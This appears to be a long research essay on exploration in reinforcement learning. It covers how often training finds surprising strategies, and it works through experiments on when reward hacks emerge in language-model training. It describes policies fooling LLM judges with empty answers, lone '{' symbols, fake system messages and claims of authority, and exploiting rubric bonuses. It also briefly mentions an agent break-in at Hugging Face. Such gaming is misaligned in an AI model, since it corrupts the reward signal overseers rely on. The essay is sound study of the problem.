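Sometimes a policy fails because it keeps trying one method when it could use another that would work. In *The Model Knows Another Way*, Cui, Long and colleagues (2026) looked for such methods in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They grouped attempts by the models' internal activity and found five general strategies that a written instruction could reliably elicit. Without an instruction, a model usually stuck to one of the five on any given problem. When every attempt in a group failed, switching to the best alternative strategy solved more problems than making further attempts with the usual one.

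The training method gives each problem two rollouts without instructions and two with each strategy, then uses the remaining rollouts where they are predicted to produce a mix of successes and failures. It also trains the model to use successful strategies without instructions. The method solved 26% of initially unsolved problems, compared with 17% for GRPO. The gain on benchmarks was smaller. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 36.9% on maths, compared with 34.6% after GRPO and 33.9% before this training.

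The same experiments contain a close parallel to a competency trap. During ordinary training, the model began to use some strategies without instructions, but instructions stopped eliciting others before the model had started choosing them on its own. Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, also found that a model's internal activity contains information about distinct strategies, but left their use in reinforcement learning to future work.

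A different approach is to show the model solved examples and gradually withdraw them. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) put two solved examples in half of the prompts at the start of training and steadily reduced that share to zero. Like the Underground strike, this made the learner try methods it would not have chosen. With GRPO, the method improved both tested models' results on all five kinds of puzzle, by 1 to 22 percentage points.

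The most striking result was for Q, a programming language used in finance that rarely appears in public code. Ordinary GRPO taught a model to write valid Q programs 89% of the time, but only 5% of its programs solved the problem. With the examples, a smaller share of programs were valid (81%), but 26% solved the problem. But with a different training algorithm, the approach helped on three kinds of puzzle and hurt on two. It also brings in outside knowledge, because another model, GPT-5.2, wrote the reasoning in the puzzle examples, so it is weaker evidence of what a model can discover for itself.

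The main results for both methods are success rates, which don't show whether wider search also led to more reward hacking. Strategy switching could increase hacking because it directs rollouts towards strategies that produce a mix of successes and failures, so a strategy that occasionally exploits a loophole may get more attempts. Solved examples could reduce hacking by helping the policy earn reward legitimately before it finds a hack, unless the examples themselves contain one.

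The closest measurement in these studies comes from Zhang and colleagues, who changed the reward instead of the search. They based 80% of the reward on whether the steps of a solution were right and 20% on the final answer. This reduced reasoning errors, and adding checks on the steps raised pass@1 on the longer problems by four or five percentage points. They call this a reduction in reward hacking, by which they mostly mean right answers from invalid reasoning, a much milder problem than rewriting a test file.

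### New to the model, but not to people

All these results concern strategies that are rare for the starting model. They provide little evidence about strategies that designers fail to foresee, because the researchers chose the tasks and knew what a solution would look like. They provide even less about strategies new to people, such as the mathematical discoveries of 2026. The closest test in these experiments was the bouncing-ball problems that needed a different kind of solution, and training barely helped on those.

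These studies also used small models. Zhang and colleagues used 100 million parameters, Sun and colleagues mainly 4 billion, and Yue and colleagues at most 32 billion. Wen and colleagues note that most public research stops at about that size because this kind of training is expensive. A larger model trained on more text may start out using many more strategies often enough for reward to reinforce them. On Manufactoria problems of medium difficulty, for example, GPT-5 had some success while the other models that Sun and colleagues tested had almost none. The largest training runs can also last longer, cover more kinds of task and let a model act, observe the result and try again. Yue and colleagues suggest that larger scale and this kind of interaction might overcome the limits they found.

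Scale could also make new strategies less likely to emerge. A stronger model succeeds more often with its usual methods, which leaves fewer failures to learn from and makes training less likely to favour other methods. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, the 14-billion-parameter models lost fewer questions than the smallest one but also gained fewer, and the models differed in training as well as size. A better test would compare pass@k before and after one of the largest training runs, but outsiders can rarely run it because companies seldom release the starting model.

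## What do well-known cases of surprising strategies show?

The best-known surprising strategies come from games, simulations and, in 2026, mathematics. People remember these cases because they were surprising, so they are unreliable evidence of how often surprises happen. We can learn more from a case if we know who was surprised, how many attempts the learner needed, what it started from and what kept it searching.

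### Flaws that surprised the designers

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI had assumed a high score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

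The strategy was probably easy to find, even though it surprised the designers. OpenAI did not publish the number of attempts, but a boat that wanders at random will eventually hit a target. Staying near targets that reappear earns more than moving on, so the reward could lead the agent to circling in small steps. Circling also earned more than anyone could score by completing the course normally, so the boat was not in a competency trap as measured by reward.

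DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, which is a reward given on the way to a goal to make the goal easier to learn. The partial credit that helped a model solve the Manufactoria problems worked the same way. A shaping reward can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based", which means roughly that it depends only on the change in some measure of progress. For example, if the boat gained a point for every metre forward along the course and lost one for every metre back, circling back to the same spot would add nothing to its score.

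*Back to Basics* (2018) tested evolution strategies, a training method that adds random noise to copies of a network's weights, has each copy play, and moves the weights towards the copies that scored best. One agent found a bug that the researchers had not known about in Q\*bert, an arcade game about hopping around a pyramid of blocks. After finishing the first level, the agent hopped about until the blocks began to flash and its score rose quickly towards a million.

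This is one of the few cases where we can count some of the unsuccessful runs. Three five-hour training runs with the method averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137 points. Three more with a rival version of evolution strategies averaged 12,775, 5,075 and 4,300. These scores suggest that only one of the six runs found the bug. The network that found it couldn't use it reliably and scored low in 22 of 30 test games.

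Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind has kept a public list of surprising strategies since 2018. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Joel Lehman and colleagues, collects similar stories from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. In one story, programs playing a version of noughts and crosses on an unlimited board evolved to make moves extremely far away, which crashed their opponents because they ran out of memory trying to represent such a large board. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* mentions an evolved circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own.

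In most of these cases, designers overlooked something in the reward or the environment. The cases show that search can find such gaps, but reports of them rarely include the number of attempts.

### A move with a one in 10,000 chance

AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, a shoulder hit on the fifth line, surprised both professional players and AlphaGo's designers. DeepMind had trained one of AlphaGo's networks to predict the moves of strong human players, and it assigned a probability of about one in 10,000 to a person playing there.

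The better action in the earlier three-action example started with the same probability, and training at first made it rarer. AlphaGo had an advantage over that policy because it looked ahead before each move. Its search concentrated on moves to which the human-trained network gave a high probability, but it added a bonus for moves it had not yet examined much. A second network, trained on positions from millions of games of self-play, estimated who would win from the positions the search reached. AlphaGo could therefore find that an unlikely move was good without first playing it.

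The same match also shows that looking ahead can find some rare moves but miss others that matter. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had also given a chance of about one in 10,000. The program had not prepared for it, played badly afterwards and lost its only game of the five.

### Opponents that keep a learner searching

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in an area with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and the seekers for finding them. According to *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), the agents had no direct incentive to explore or to touch the objects.

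After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build shelters from the boxes. The seekers took another 75 million episodes to learn to climb in with a ramp. Only 10 million episodes later, the hiders were taking the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them in place. Together, these developments took about 110 million episodes, roughly 1,400 times the number of rollouts in one of Lyu and colleagues' training runs. The comparison is rough because Lyu and colleagues started with a model already trained on a great deal of text, while the hide-and-seek agents started from scratch.

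Baker and colleagues expected locking the ramps to be the last new strategy, but two more followed. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, because the simulation let an agent move a box while standing on it. The hiders then learned to lock the boxes as well.

The opponents kept this search going. Before the hiders built shelters, a seeker gained little by using a ramp. Once they had shelters, ordinary chasing earned much less, so the rare episodes in which a seeker got over a wall earned well above the average, and training reinforced them strongly. An improving opponent acts like an aspiration level that rises whenever the learner reaches it. It also changes which actions earn reward, whereas raising the target on a fixed task does not. Baker and colleagues also found that scale was critical to getting through the successive stages.

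AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, needed more than practice against copies of itself. In StarCraft, a new plan may pay off only after thousands of suitable actions, so random variation will almost never complete one. Oriol Vinyals and colleagues therefore trained AlphaStar to imitate human games first. During reinforcement learning, they penalised it for moving too far from the way it played after that training, and rewarded some agents for following openings from human games.

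Self-play can also cycle through strategies without making progress. If strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, an agent may learn each in turn and forget how to counter the previous one. To address this, Vinyals and colleagues trained AlphaStar in a league of current and past agents, some of them trained specifically to find weaknesses in the others. AlphaStar eventually ranked above 99.8% of active human players. However, much of the variety in its strategies came from human games and from a league designed to preserve that variety.

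### What the best Go programs missed

KataGo is a freely available Go program that learned by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how Tony Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary learned to lead KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group, and then to surround the ring. KataGo did not detect the threat until it was too late to save the stones.

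The adversary could beat KataGo even when KataGo searched more, using up to ten million steps of look-ahead per move. A Go expert on the research team learned to carry out the attack without a computer and won convincingly against a range of superhuman programs, so the weakness was not limited to KataGo.

The hot stove effect mostly preserves underestimates, but KataGo's overestimate of how safe its rings were also lasted through millions of games. Training could correct it only if an opponent attacked the rings, and KataGo's training opponent was another copy of itself, which presumably made the same mistake. Wang and colleagues' adversary was rewarded for beating this one opponent, so its training favored keeping a strategy that would be poor against most others.

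KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training, with limited success. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a retrained adversary that won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. The developers added more positions in February 2024, and another adversary won 56% of its games against the May version, even when KataGo used 65,536 steps of look-ahead per move. The added training helped, since the original attack had won more often against an unprotected KataGo. But the newer attack used the same general idea, with a larger, more oblong ring, and people handle such positions easily.

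KataGo became strong with very little practice at one kind of position, and its results showed no sign of a problem. This is close to a competency trap, except that the neglected skill mattered only against an opponent KataGo never faced in training.

### Mathematical discoveries in 2026

The mathematical results of 2026 are better candidates for strategies that are new to people. In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two assumptions that computer scientists had relied on for years. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about $n^2$ steps for $n$ numbers. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the textbook method takes about $n^3$ steps for $n$ points. The assumptions were that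 nobody could lower these exponents. The new algorithms lower them to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

For a list of a million numbers, the first improvement would save only about 1% even if each step took no longer than before. But it surprised specialists because it disproved the assumption. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a text from about two years earlier that describes both assumptions as widely believed. The text's author believed them too.

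Claude, Anthropic's model, found the central algorithm while working on something else. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal research version to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that depended on a related problem being hard. It instead found a faster algorithm for typical cases of that problem and then for the worst case, in a session of 16 million output tokens with no human input. (Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the result.)

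The algorithm adapts a matrix multiplication method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982. Both problems reduce to finding selected entries in the product of two long, thin matrices, and the algorithm skips operations that matter only for the other entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had already tried similar approaches without success, using other algebraic identities, including a better-known one. This resembles the hot stove effect, because poor early results led people to set aside an approach that would have worked with an older identity.

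Vassilevska Williams later tested how much that approach mattered. She gave two public Claude models the notes from an earlier attempt, Coppersmith's paper, and a related set of conjectures. Each model refuted the conjectures in under half an hour, and with one more prompt produced an algorithm of the kind needed for 3SUM and shortest paths. Without the notes, neither model could refute the conjectures in three tries. These are few runs, but they suggest knowing which approach to try made a large difference. The internal model had presumably not seen the unpublished notes, so it had to find the approach itself.

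In November, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's research system, which ran copies of a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day. The system later improved the result twice while working on related problems.

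Aaronson helped pose the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in 2009, so the statement that AI proved was not itself a surprise. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) was pleased that the conjecture had turned out to be true, and thought people would very likely have proved it given some more years. He also wrote that he didn't know what PSI's system had contributed beyond the model itself.

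In December, Anthropic published a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem. A linear operator is a transformation of a space, and the question was whether every bounded one on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero point and the whole space. Claude constructed an operator that has no such subspace. This must have surprised some specialists, since *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) lists two papers from 2023 that claimed the opposite. Go Check Yourself ran the proof through three separate computer checkers, and it passed them all.

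This search also used another model's recent work. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on the Spanish blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, explains that Claude was already working on the proof when, on 5 November, it read a construction from OpenAI's October result on an easier version of the problem. Claude had its own proof on 14 November. OpenAI's construction kept the blocks of the operator separate, while Claude's linked copies of a block through small perturbations.

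### How the models searched

The fullest account of such a search is Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026), which describes an earlier result. A staff member who was not a mathematician asked an unreleased Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unproved. The hypothesis is that certain zeros of a function connected with the prime numbers all lie on one line. Claude didn't prove it, but it showed that at least 67.2% of these zeros are on the line, up from the previous minimum of 41.6%.

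The model first tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When the staff member asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, called subagents. Two developed the key ideas, with contributions from 13 others. Another 30 tried to develop new ideas and failed, and most of the rest checked the arguments. The subagents ran thousands of numerical tests against known zeros, and the two sessions used 31 million output tokens in total.

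The final result combined one group's recent work with a paper from 2000. This resembles the earlier experiments on combining string functions, but nobody had told Claude which pieces to combine or that combining them would produce anything.

Claude was also sceptical at first that it could make meaningful progress. The staff member mostly sent messages such as "keep going", and Anthropic thinks these helped. Pessimism can trap a capable learner, as it trapped Zhu and Zhao's simulated agents. The encouragement may have offset Claude's scepticism, but Anthropic doesn't describe a comparison run without the messages.

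The mathematical cases differ from most reinforcement learning in how success can be checked. A familiar argument that doesn't prove the theorem is a failure, so a model that checks its work carefully has no reason to settle for one. Numerical tests can rule out bad ideas early, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, accepts only complete proofs. In the boat race, by contrast, the score rewarded behavior the agent's designers had not wanted.

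Reinforcement learning probably contributed to all of these results, since developers use it to train models to reason at length. But Anthropic has not published how much it contributed, how it trained these models, or how often they would have solved the same problems before reinforcement learning. The models carried out the searches described here when they were already in use, by generating text, running programs and reading papers. These results show that trained models can find strategies new to people, but not whether reinforcement learning made those strategies possible or only more likely.

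### Why a list of surprises gives no rate

To estimate how often searches find surprising strategies, we would also need to know how many found nothing surprising, and almost nobody reports those. Researchers have little reason to announce that a simulated boat finished its race normally, or that a model worked on a conjecture for three days and made no progress.

OpenAI's mathematical results illustrate the problem. In the summer of 2026, it published proofs for ten problems whose main result had not advanced for at least a decade, and estimated that each proof cost under $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. At $2,000 per attempt, ten proofs from ten attempts would mean a success rate of 100% and a cost of $2,000 per solution, while ten proofs from 200 attempts would mean 5% and $40,000. Zvi, in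 *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, also noted that the price should include the failed attempts.

OpenAI followed with a much larger release of 372 results on 6 October. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, called that day one of the biggest in the history of mathematics. A month later, he said he had been surprised not to see his own conjecture among the results, and assumed that OpenAI had tried it. If he is right, OpenAI's attempt was one of the failures missing from the list, and we can guess that it happened only because another company succeeded.

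Lists can also leave out surprises. Lehman and colleagues collected their stories partly because researchers tend to treat such episodes as bugs and fix them without publishing them. Companies may also have commercial or legal reasons not to publish. Missing successes make a strategy look rarer than it is, while missing failures make it look more common, and we don't know whether more successes or failures are missing. The same applies to collections of reward hacks by language models and to single incidents such as the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July 2026.

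A single confirmed case shows that a strategy is possible, and patterns that recur across a long list of cases can suggest where to look for flaws. A developer can use Krakovna's list to check a new environment for known kinds of loophole.

Even a count of every attempt gives only a rough estimate of the chance of finding a surprising strategy when there are few attempts. If one of three training runs finds the Q\*bert bug, a standard 95% confidence interval for the chance per run goes from about 1% to about 90%. The estimate also applies only to the training method, game and amount of training used.

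First Proof, a mathematics challenge from early 2026, is a better example of how to measure success. Leading experts chose ten research problems they had already solved. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) gave an internal model's attempts at all ten. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, OpenAI thought after feedback from experts that at least five were likely to be correct, but one it had been confident in turned out to be wrong. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American that he had expected two or three clearly correct solutions from publicly available models, and that ten would have been very surprising.

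Newer models have since done much better, but the method is still sound because it counts failures. The method measures how often a model solves a stated problem, not how often it finds a strategy nobody had in mind. To get a comparable rate for loopholes, researchers would have to decide before training which loopholes to look for and how many runs to do, then report every run.

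## How likely is training to find a given loophole?

Experiments on language models can supply the counts that are missing from the famous cases, because researchers can list the loopholes before training and record every run. The easiest thing to work out is the chance that a hack turns up at all. If each rollout has a probability $p$ of containing it and a run has $N$ rollouts, the chance that at least one rollout contains it is

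$$1-(1-p)^N$$

For a run of 76,800 rollouts, the length that Lyu and colleagues used, the formula gives:

| Chance per rollout | Expected number in the run | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7.7 | 99.95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.77 | 54% |
| 1 in a million | 0.08 | 7% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.008 | 0.8% |

A run ten times as long would give a one-in-a-million hack a 54% chance of appearing. But $N$ should include only the rollouts on tasks that have the loophole. If 1% of tasks have it, only 768 rollouts in a run of 76,800 count, so a hack that the policy tries once in 1,000 attempts also has a 54% chance.

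### One find is rarely enough

A hack that turns up once and earns a reward becomes only slightly more likely. Suppose a hack grows from 1% to 6% of responses while earning 400 rewards. If each reward raised its probability by the same proportion, each one raised it by about 0.45%. One reward would then take a much rarer hack from 1 in 100,000 responses to 1.0045 in 100,000. With 256 rollouts per step, the policy would take about 390 more steps, on average, to produce it again.

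Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how a kind of answer spreads or dies out under GRPO. If there are only two kinds, their equation for the share $x$ of one of them amounts to

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\eta\,\frac{d}{\sigma}\,x^2(1-x)^2$$

where $d$ is how much more often the scorer accepts this kind than the other, $\sigma$ is the spread of rewards and $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. If $d$ is negative, the share shrinks. If $x$ is zero, it stays at zero. When $x$ is small, growth is roughly proportional to $x^2$, because the policy rarely samples the answer and a given push on its logit adds little to a small probability. If $\sigma$ stays about the same, an answer that starts half as common takes about twice as long to take off.

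Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model never tries a hack or isn't reliably rewarded for it, in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained small models on sums with decimals, using a checker rigged to accept any answer that contained the word "python". Two models learned to write Python-like code with made-up results, and almost stopped getting the sums right. A third, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never wrote the word during training, so it learned arithmetic much as it would have with an accurate checker.

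When the checker accepted wrong "python" answers only half the time, the models no longer learned to rely on the hack. At the start, the hack was still rewarded more often than honest answers, because the models got only about 20% of sums right. Their arithmetic probably improved faster than the hack could spread, so honest answers were soon rewarded more often.

### Predicting which hack comes first

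Lyu and colleagues measured how much reward a hack needs before it becomes common. Their 1.5-billion-parameter policy answered maths problems, and a language model judged the answers. The 14 families of empty answers that might fool the judge included "{", "Thought process:", the single word "True", fake system messages and claims that the answer was correct.

The policy hardly ever gave such answers by itself, so the researchers introduced them through fine-tuning. They trained it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of these with answers that followed each pattern. They made three versions and rotated the percentages so that each pattern had each percentage once, regardless of how often the judges accepted it.

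Before each run, they measured how likely the policy was to produce each pattern and the share of 471 problems on which the judge accepted it. Multiplying the two gives the pattern's exposure. The exposure is reported below as the number of rewards the pattern should earn per step at the start of training, which is the product times the 256 rollouts in a step. They counted a pattern as taken up when its share of wrong but accepted answers had risen by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

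In 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges, the policy took up at least one pattern. In all 12, the first pattern it took up was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest judge error rate (how often the judge accepted it) in 6 of the 12 runs, and the highest propensity in 2. In 5 of the 12, it ranked highest on neither measure.

Ten further runs tested predictions recorded before training. In four of them, a rule rejected one pattern, to imitate a developer who patches one loophole. Exposure correctly predicted the first pattern exploited in three of these four runs, and the judge's error rate did so in none. Patching the pattern that had prevailed in the original run delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one case and 20 in another, because the policy switched to a different hack.

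In each of the other six runs, they seeded only two patterns, making up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose pairs in which one pattern was more common and the judge accepted the other more often. In all six runs, the model exploited the more common pattern first. The table shows one run for each pair.

| Pair | Pattern | Propensity | Judge accepts | Exposure per step | First taken up |
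| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | step 60 |
| A | Empty explanation | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | |
| B | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | step 40 |
| B | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | |
| C | Empty explanation | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | step 60 |
| C | Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | |

The 12 successes in the main runs are weaker evidence than they look, because those runs started from only three fine-tuned policies, while the six runs with pairs each had their own. The judge's error rate also predicted well whether a pattern would take off at all. Given one pattern that did and one that didn't, ranking them by error rate was correct about 94% of the time in the runs with the four main judges, compared with 97% for exposure. The error rate is informative here because the policy's propensity to produce a pattern doesn't matter if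 the judge never accepts it.

### How many rewards a hack needs

In the main runs, patterns began to increase rapidly after being rewarded between 234 and 804 times. The step at which this happened was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, consistent with the equation from Rad and colleagues. The formula fitted by Lyu and colleagues puts the onset at about step 67 for an exposure of 4, step 138 for 2 and step 281 for 1.

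No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off in the main runs. That cut-off depends partly on the length of the runs, because a pattern that starts at 1 reward per step would be expected to take off just before a 300-step run ends.

Exposure also predicts only which hack comes first. Once a hack makes up most of each group, the group's average reward approaches the rate at which the judge accepts that hack. Another pattern can then become more common only if the judge accepts it more often and the policy still produces it. In three of the four runs with pairs A and B, the pattern that the judge accepted more often had replaced the hack that came first by step 300.

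In the fourth, the policy kept using claims of authority, which the judge had accepted 61% of the time before training. Empty explanations, with a 90% acceptance rate, would have earned more reward, but the policy had stopped producing them. As measured by reward, the policy was in a competency trap, because relying on one hack kept it from using a higher-reward one.

### What happens without seeding

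The untouched policy gave 19 such answers in 174,760 responses. At that rate, the 14 families would have a combined exposure below 0.03 rewards per step, even if a judge accepted every one. That is about 70 times less than the exposure of any pattern that the policy exploited first. None of the runs without seeding led to exploitation within 300 steps.

A run of that length will almost certainly contain at least one such answer, but the expected number is about eight, far fewer than the hundreds of rewards that the seeded patterns needed.

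For a longer run with an exposure of 0.03, the fitted formula would put the onset at about 10,400 steps, or 2.7 million rollouts. If the hacks needed the same 234 to 804 rewards but became no more common before onset, they would take between 7,800 and 26,800 steps. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the exposures that Lyu and colleagues tested. They also treat 14 families as one and assume that the judge accepts all of them. The most doubtful assumption is that thousands of steps of other changes to the policy would leave the hacks' propensity unchanged. In the experiments, seeded patterns became rarer unless the judge accepted them.

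Propensity can rise too, and one earlier experiment found hacks much sooner without any seeding. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a policy with 7 billion parameters on maths, using a judge that they had fine-tuned to mark answers more accurately. After about 450 training iterations, the reward rose sharply while the policy's true accuracy did not. The policy had started to answer with single symbols such as "{" or long stretches of gibberish. (These discoveries led to the list from which Lyu and colleagues took 13 of their 14 families.)

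The policy in that experiment was a base model that had not yet learned to answer instructions neatly, so it may have produced stray symbols more often than the smaller model did. Whatever the reason, a run without seeding can find these hacks in hundreds of steps.

Huang and colleagues also ran the training with the original judge, which had not been fine-tuned. It accepted many empty answers in tests, but the policy didn't exploit it. They suggested that their policies weren't strong enough. Exposure is another possible explanation. When Lyu and colleagues tested the same two judges, the fine-tuned one accepted "{" on 63% of problems and the original on 13%. On hard problems, seeded policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. The fine-tuned judge was nevertheless more accurate on ordinary answers.

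A judge's error rate can also change during training, because the answers it scores change. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty scorers, describes a judge that had no correct answer to compare against and rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. A measurement taken before training may therefore understate a hack's exposure later in training.

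Sampling more can also find more hacks. In *SimHack*, generating more rollouts for each prompt could make hacking start earlier. But 30 times as many rollouts per step wouldn't necessarily make a hack spread 30 times as fast. An update usually averages over its rollouts, so each reward has less effect in a larger batch.

### Why hard prompts matter

Lyu and colleagues ran their four main judges on hard and easy problems. Before training, the policy solved the hard problems in one or two of eight attempts and the easy ones in five to seven. It adopted hacks in 7 of the 12 runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 matching runs on easy ones. On easy problems, even a pattern with an exposure of 9.4 did not spread.

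The difference comes from the other responses in the group. Early in training on easy problems, the judges that were vulnerable to these hacks accepted 61% to 67% of all responses. A hack that gets past the judge 63% of the time does no better than the average response, so GRPO gives it no advantage on average. On hard problems the judges accepted only 19% to 23%, so the same hack beat the average by about 40 percentage points. Each accepted hack also got an advantage about 2.6 times as large as on easy problems. The easy and hard problems came partly from different sources, but the gap in advantage remained when comparing problems from one source.

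On hard problems, GRPO reinforces the policy's successful hacks more strongly, because few honest answers are earning reward. The policy doesn't start trying more alternatives on these problems, as a firm does when it falls short of its target. If a task has a loophole and is impossible to do honestly, every success will be a hack.

The order of the problems may matter for the same reason. In *SimHack*, training that moved from easy to difficult problems led to hacking sooner than many other orders did. This may be because the difficult problems arrive together late in training, when few correct solutions are left to compete with a hack the policy has already found.

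Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found that even very common errors may not spread if correct solutions earn the same reward. The experiment used a standard set of programming tasks with about three tests each, which accepted some programs that a stricter set of about 105 tests would reject. On the tasks with known gaps in their tests, 46% of the programs that earned reward failed the stricter tests. Yet the overall share of rewarded programs that failed them didn't grow during 400 steps of training in any of the three small models tested, or in a follow-up of 800 steps.

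When a correct program and a faulty one both pass, they get the same reward, so GRPO has no basis for preferring the faulty one. The faulty programs also had little in common. In the largest group of errors, all 55 programs that were confirmed as wrong were different, so there was no single trick for training to reinforce. (An audit for the main model found that only about 48% of the programs failing the stricter tests were really wrong. The others failed for reasons such as faults in the tests.)

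### Hacks that accompany honest work

Some hacks become more common before the loophole has added much reward, because they tend to appear in good answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using an environment called CHERRL. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to follow instructions and answer health questions. One judge scored the quality of each answer, and another added 0.5 if the answer had a feature chosen as the loophole, such as particular words or praise for itself.

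Each of the eight runs had one feature. An odds ratio from the first 60 steps measured whether that feature accompanied honest success. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step of onset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 |
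| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Warm tone | not given | none |
| Health | Warm tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health | Fixed layout | not given | none |

Within each kind of task, the features that most often accompanied success had the earliest onset. When an answer succeeds, training reinforces everything in it, including features that didn't contribute to the success. A feature that is more common in poor answers becomes rarer as the policy improves, unless its bonus is large enough to offset the decline.

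Six runs are too few to be sure of this, and rarity may explain some of the timing. Wang and colleagues think the policy never exploited two of the features because they were so rare in those tasks, and a feature that starts out rare would also tend to have a late onset. The exact onset steps also depend on the threshold chosen. For the fixed layout, the onset could be anywhere from step 301 to step 443.

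Increasing the bonus had less effect than one might expect. Raising it from 0.3 to 1 moved the onset for particular words in health answers from step 133 to step 70, and the onset for the fixed layout from step 316 to step 262. The fixed layout also spread slowly after its onset, regardless of the bonus size. When asked directly to use it, the model succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. So a hack that takes some skill may spread slowly even after the policy has found it.

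Egashira and colleagues found more evidence that hacks can spread alongside good answers. They trained about 60 copies of a model on the same kind of sums, each with a checker that accepted any answer containing a certain three-word phrase. Before training, each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the model's answers. The less common phrases generally spread if they had been more frequent in correct answers, and faded if they had been more frequent in wrong ones.

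For example, the phrase "add the first" appeared in 5.1% of answers at the start of training, usually in good ones. It spread, and the model stopped improving at 72% correct. "Let me verify" initially appeared in 5.9% of answers, but more often in poor ones. That phrase faded, and the model reached 89% correct.

A lone "{" can't spread this way because it replaces the solution. But reading a project's history is often part of honest work, so training may make the policy more likely to read it even before the policy has learned to copy a fix it finds there.

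### How far these results extend

Most of these policies had between 1 and 7 billion parameters. Egashira and colleagues repeated their main experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model, which learned to write the same two trigger words. But a model has to write a word before it can learn that the word earns reward, so this result is weak evidence of how well larger models find hacks that they almost never produce. Larger policies may also find hacks outside the 14 families that Lyu and colleagues looked for.

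Seeding is another limitation, because it shows what happens to a hack at a given propensity but not how a policy would reach that propensity naturally. Seeding may also affect the timing. In the six runs with only two seeded patterns, hacks took off about a third earlier than the formula predicted (at 62% to 73% of the predicted step), even though exposures were similar to those used to fit it. This is another reason not to rely on the formula at 0.03.

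Finally, most of these hacks need only a string, a phrase or a stylistic habit, and none needs a plan. Suppose a hack takes three unusual steps, and the policy has a 1% chance of taking each one. If the steps are independent, the policy completes the hack once in a million rollouts on average, and a run of 76,800 rollouts has a 7% chance of containing it. But if the policy produces the whole plan in 1% of rollouts and then carries it out, the same run contains about 768 examples.

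## Can the discovery of a loophole be forecast before training?

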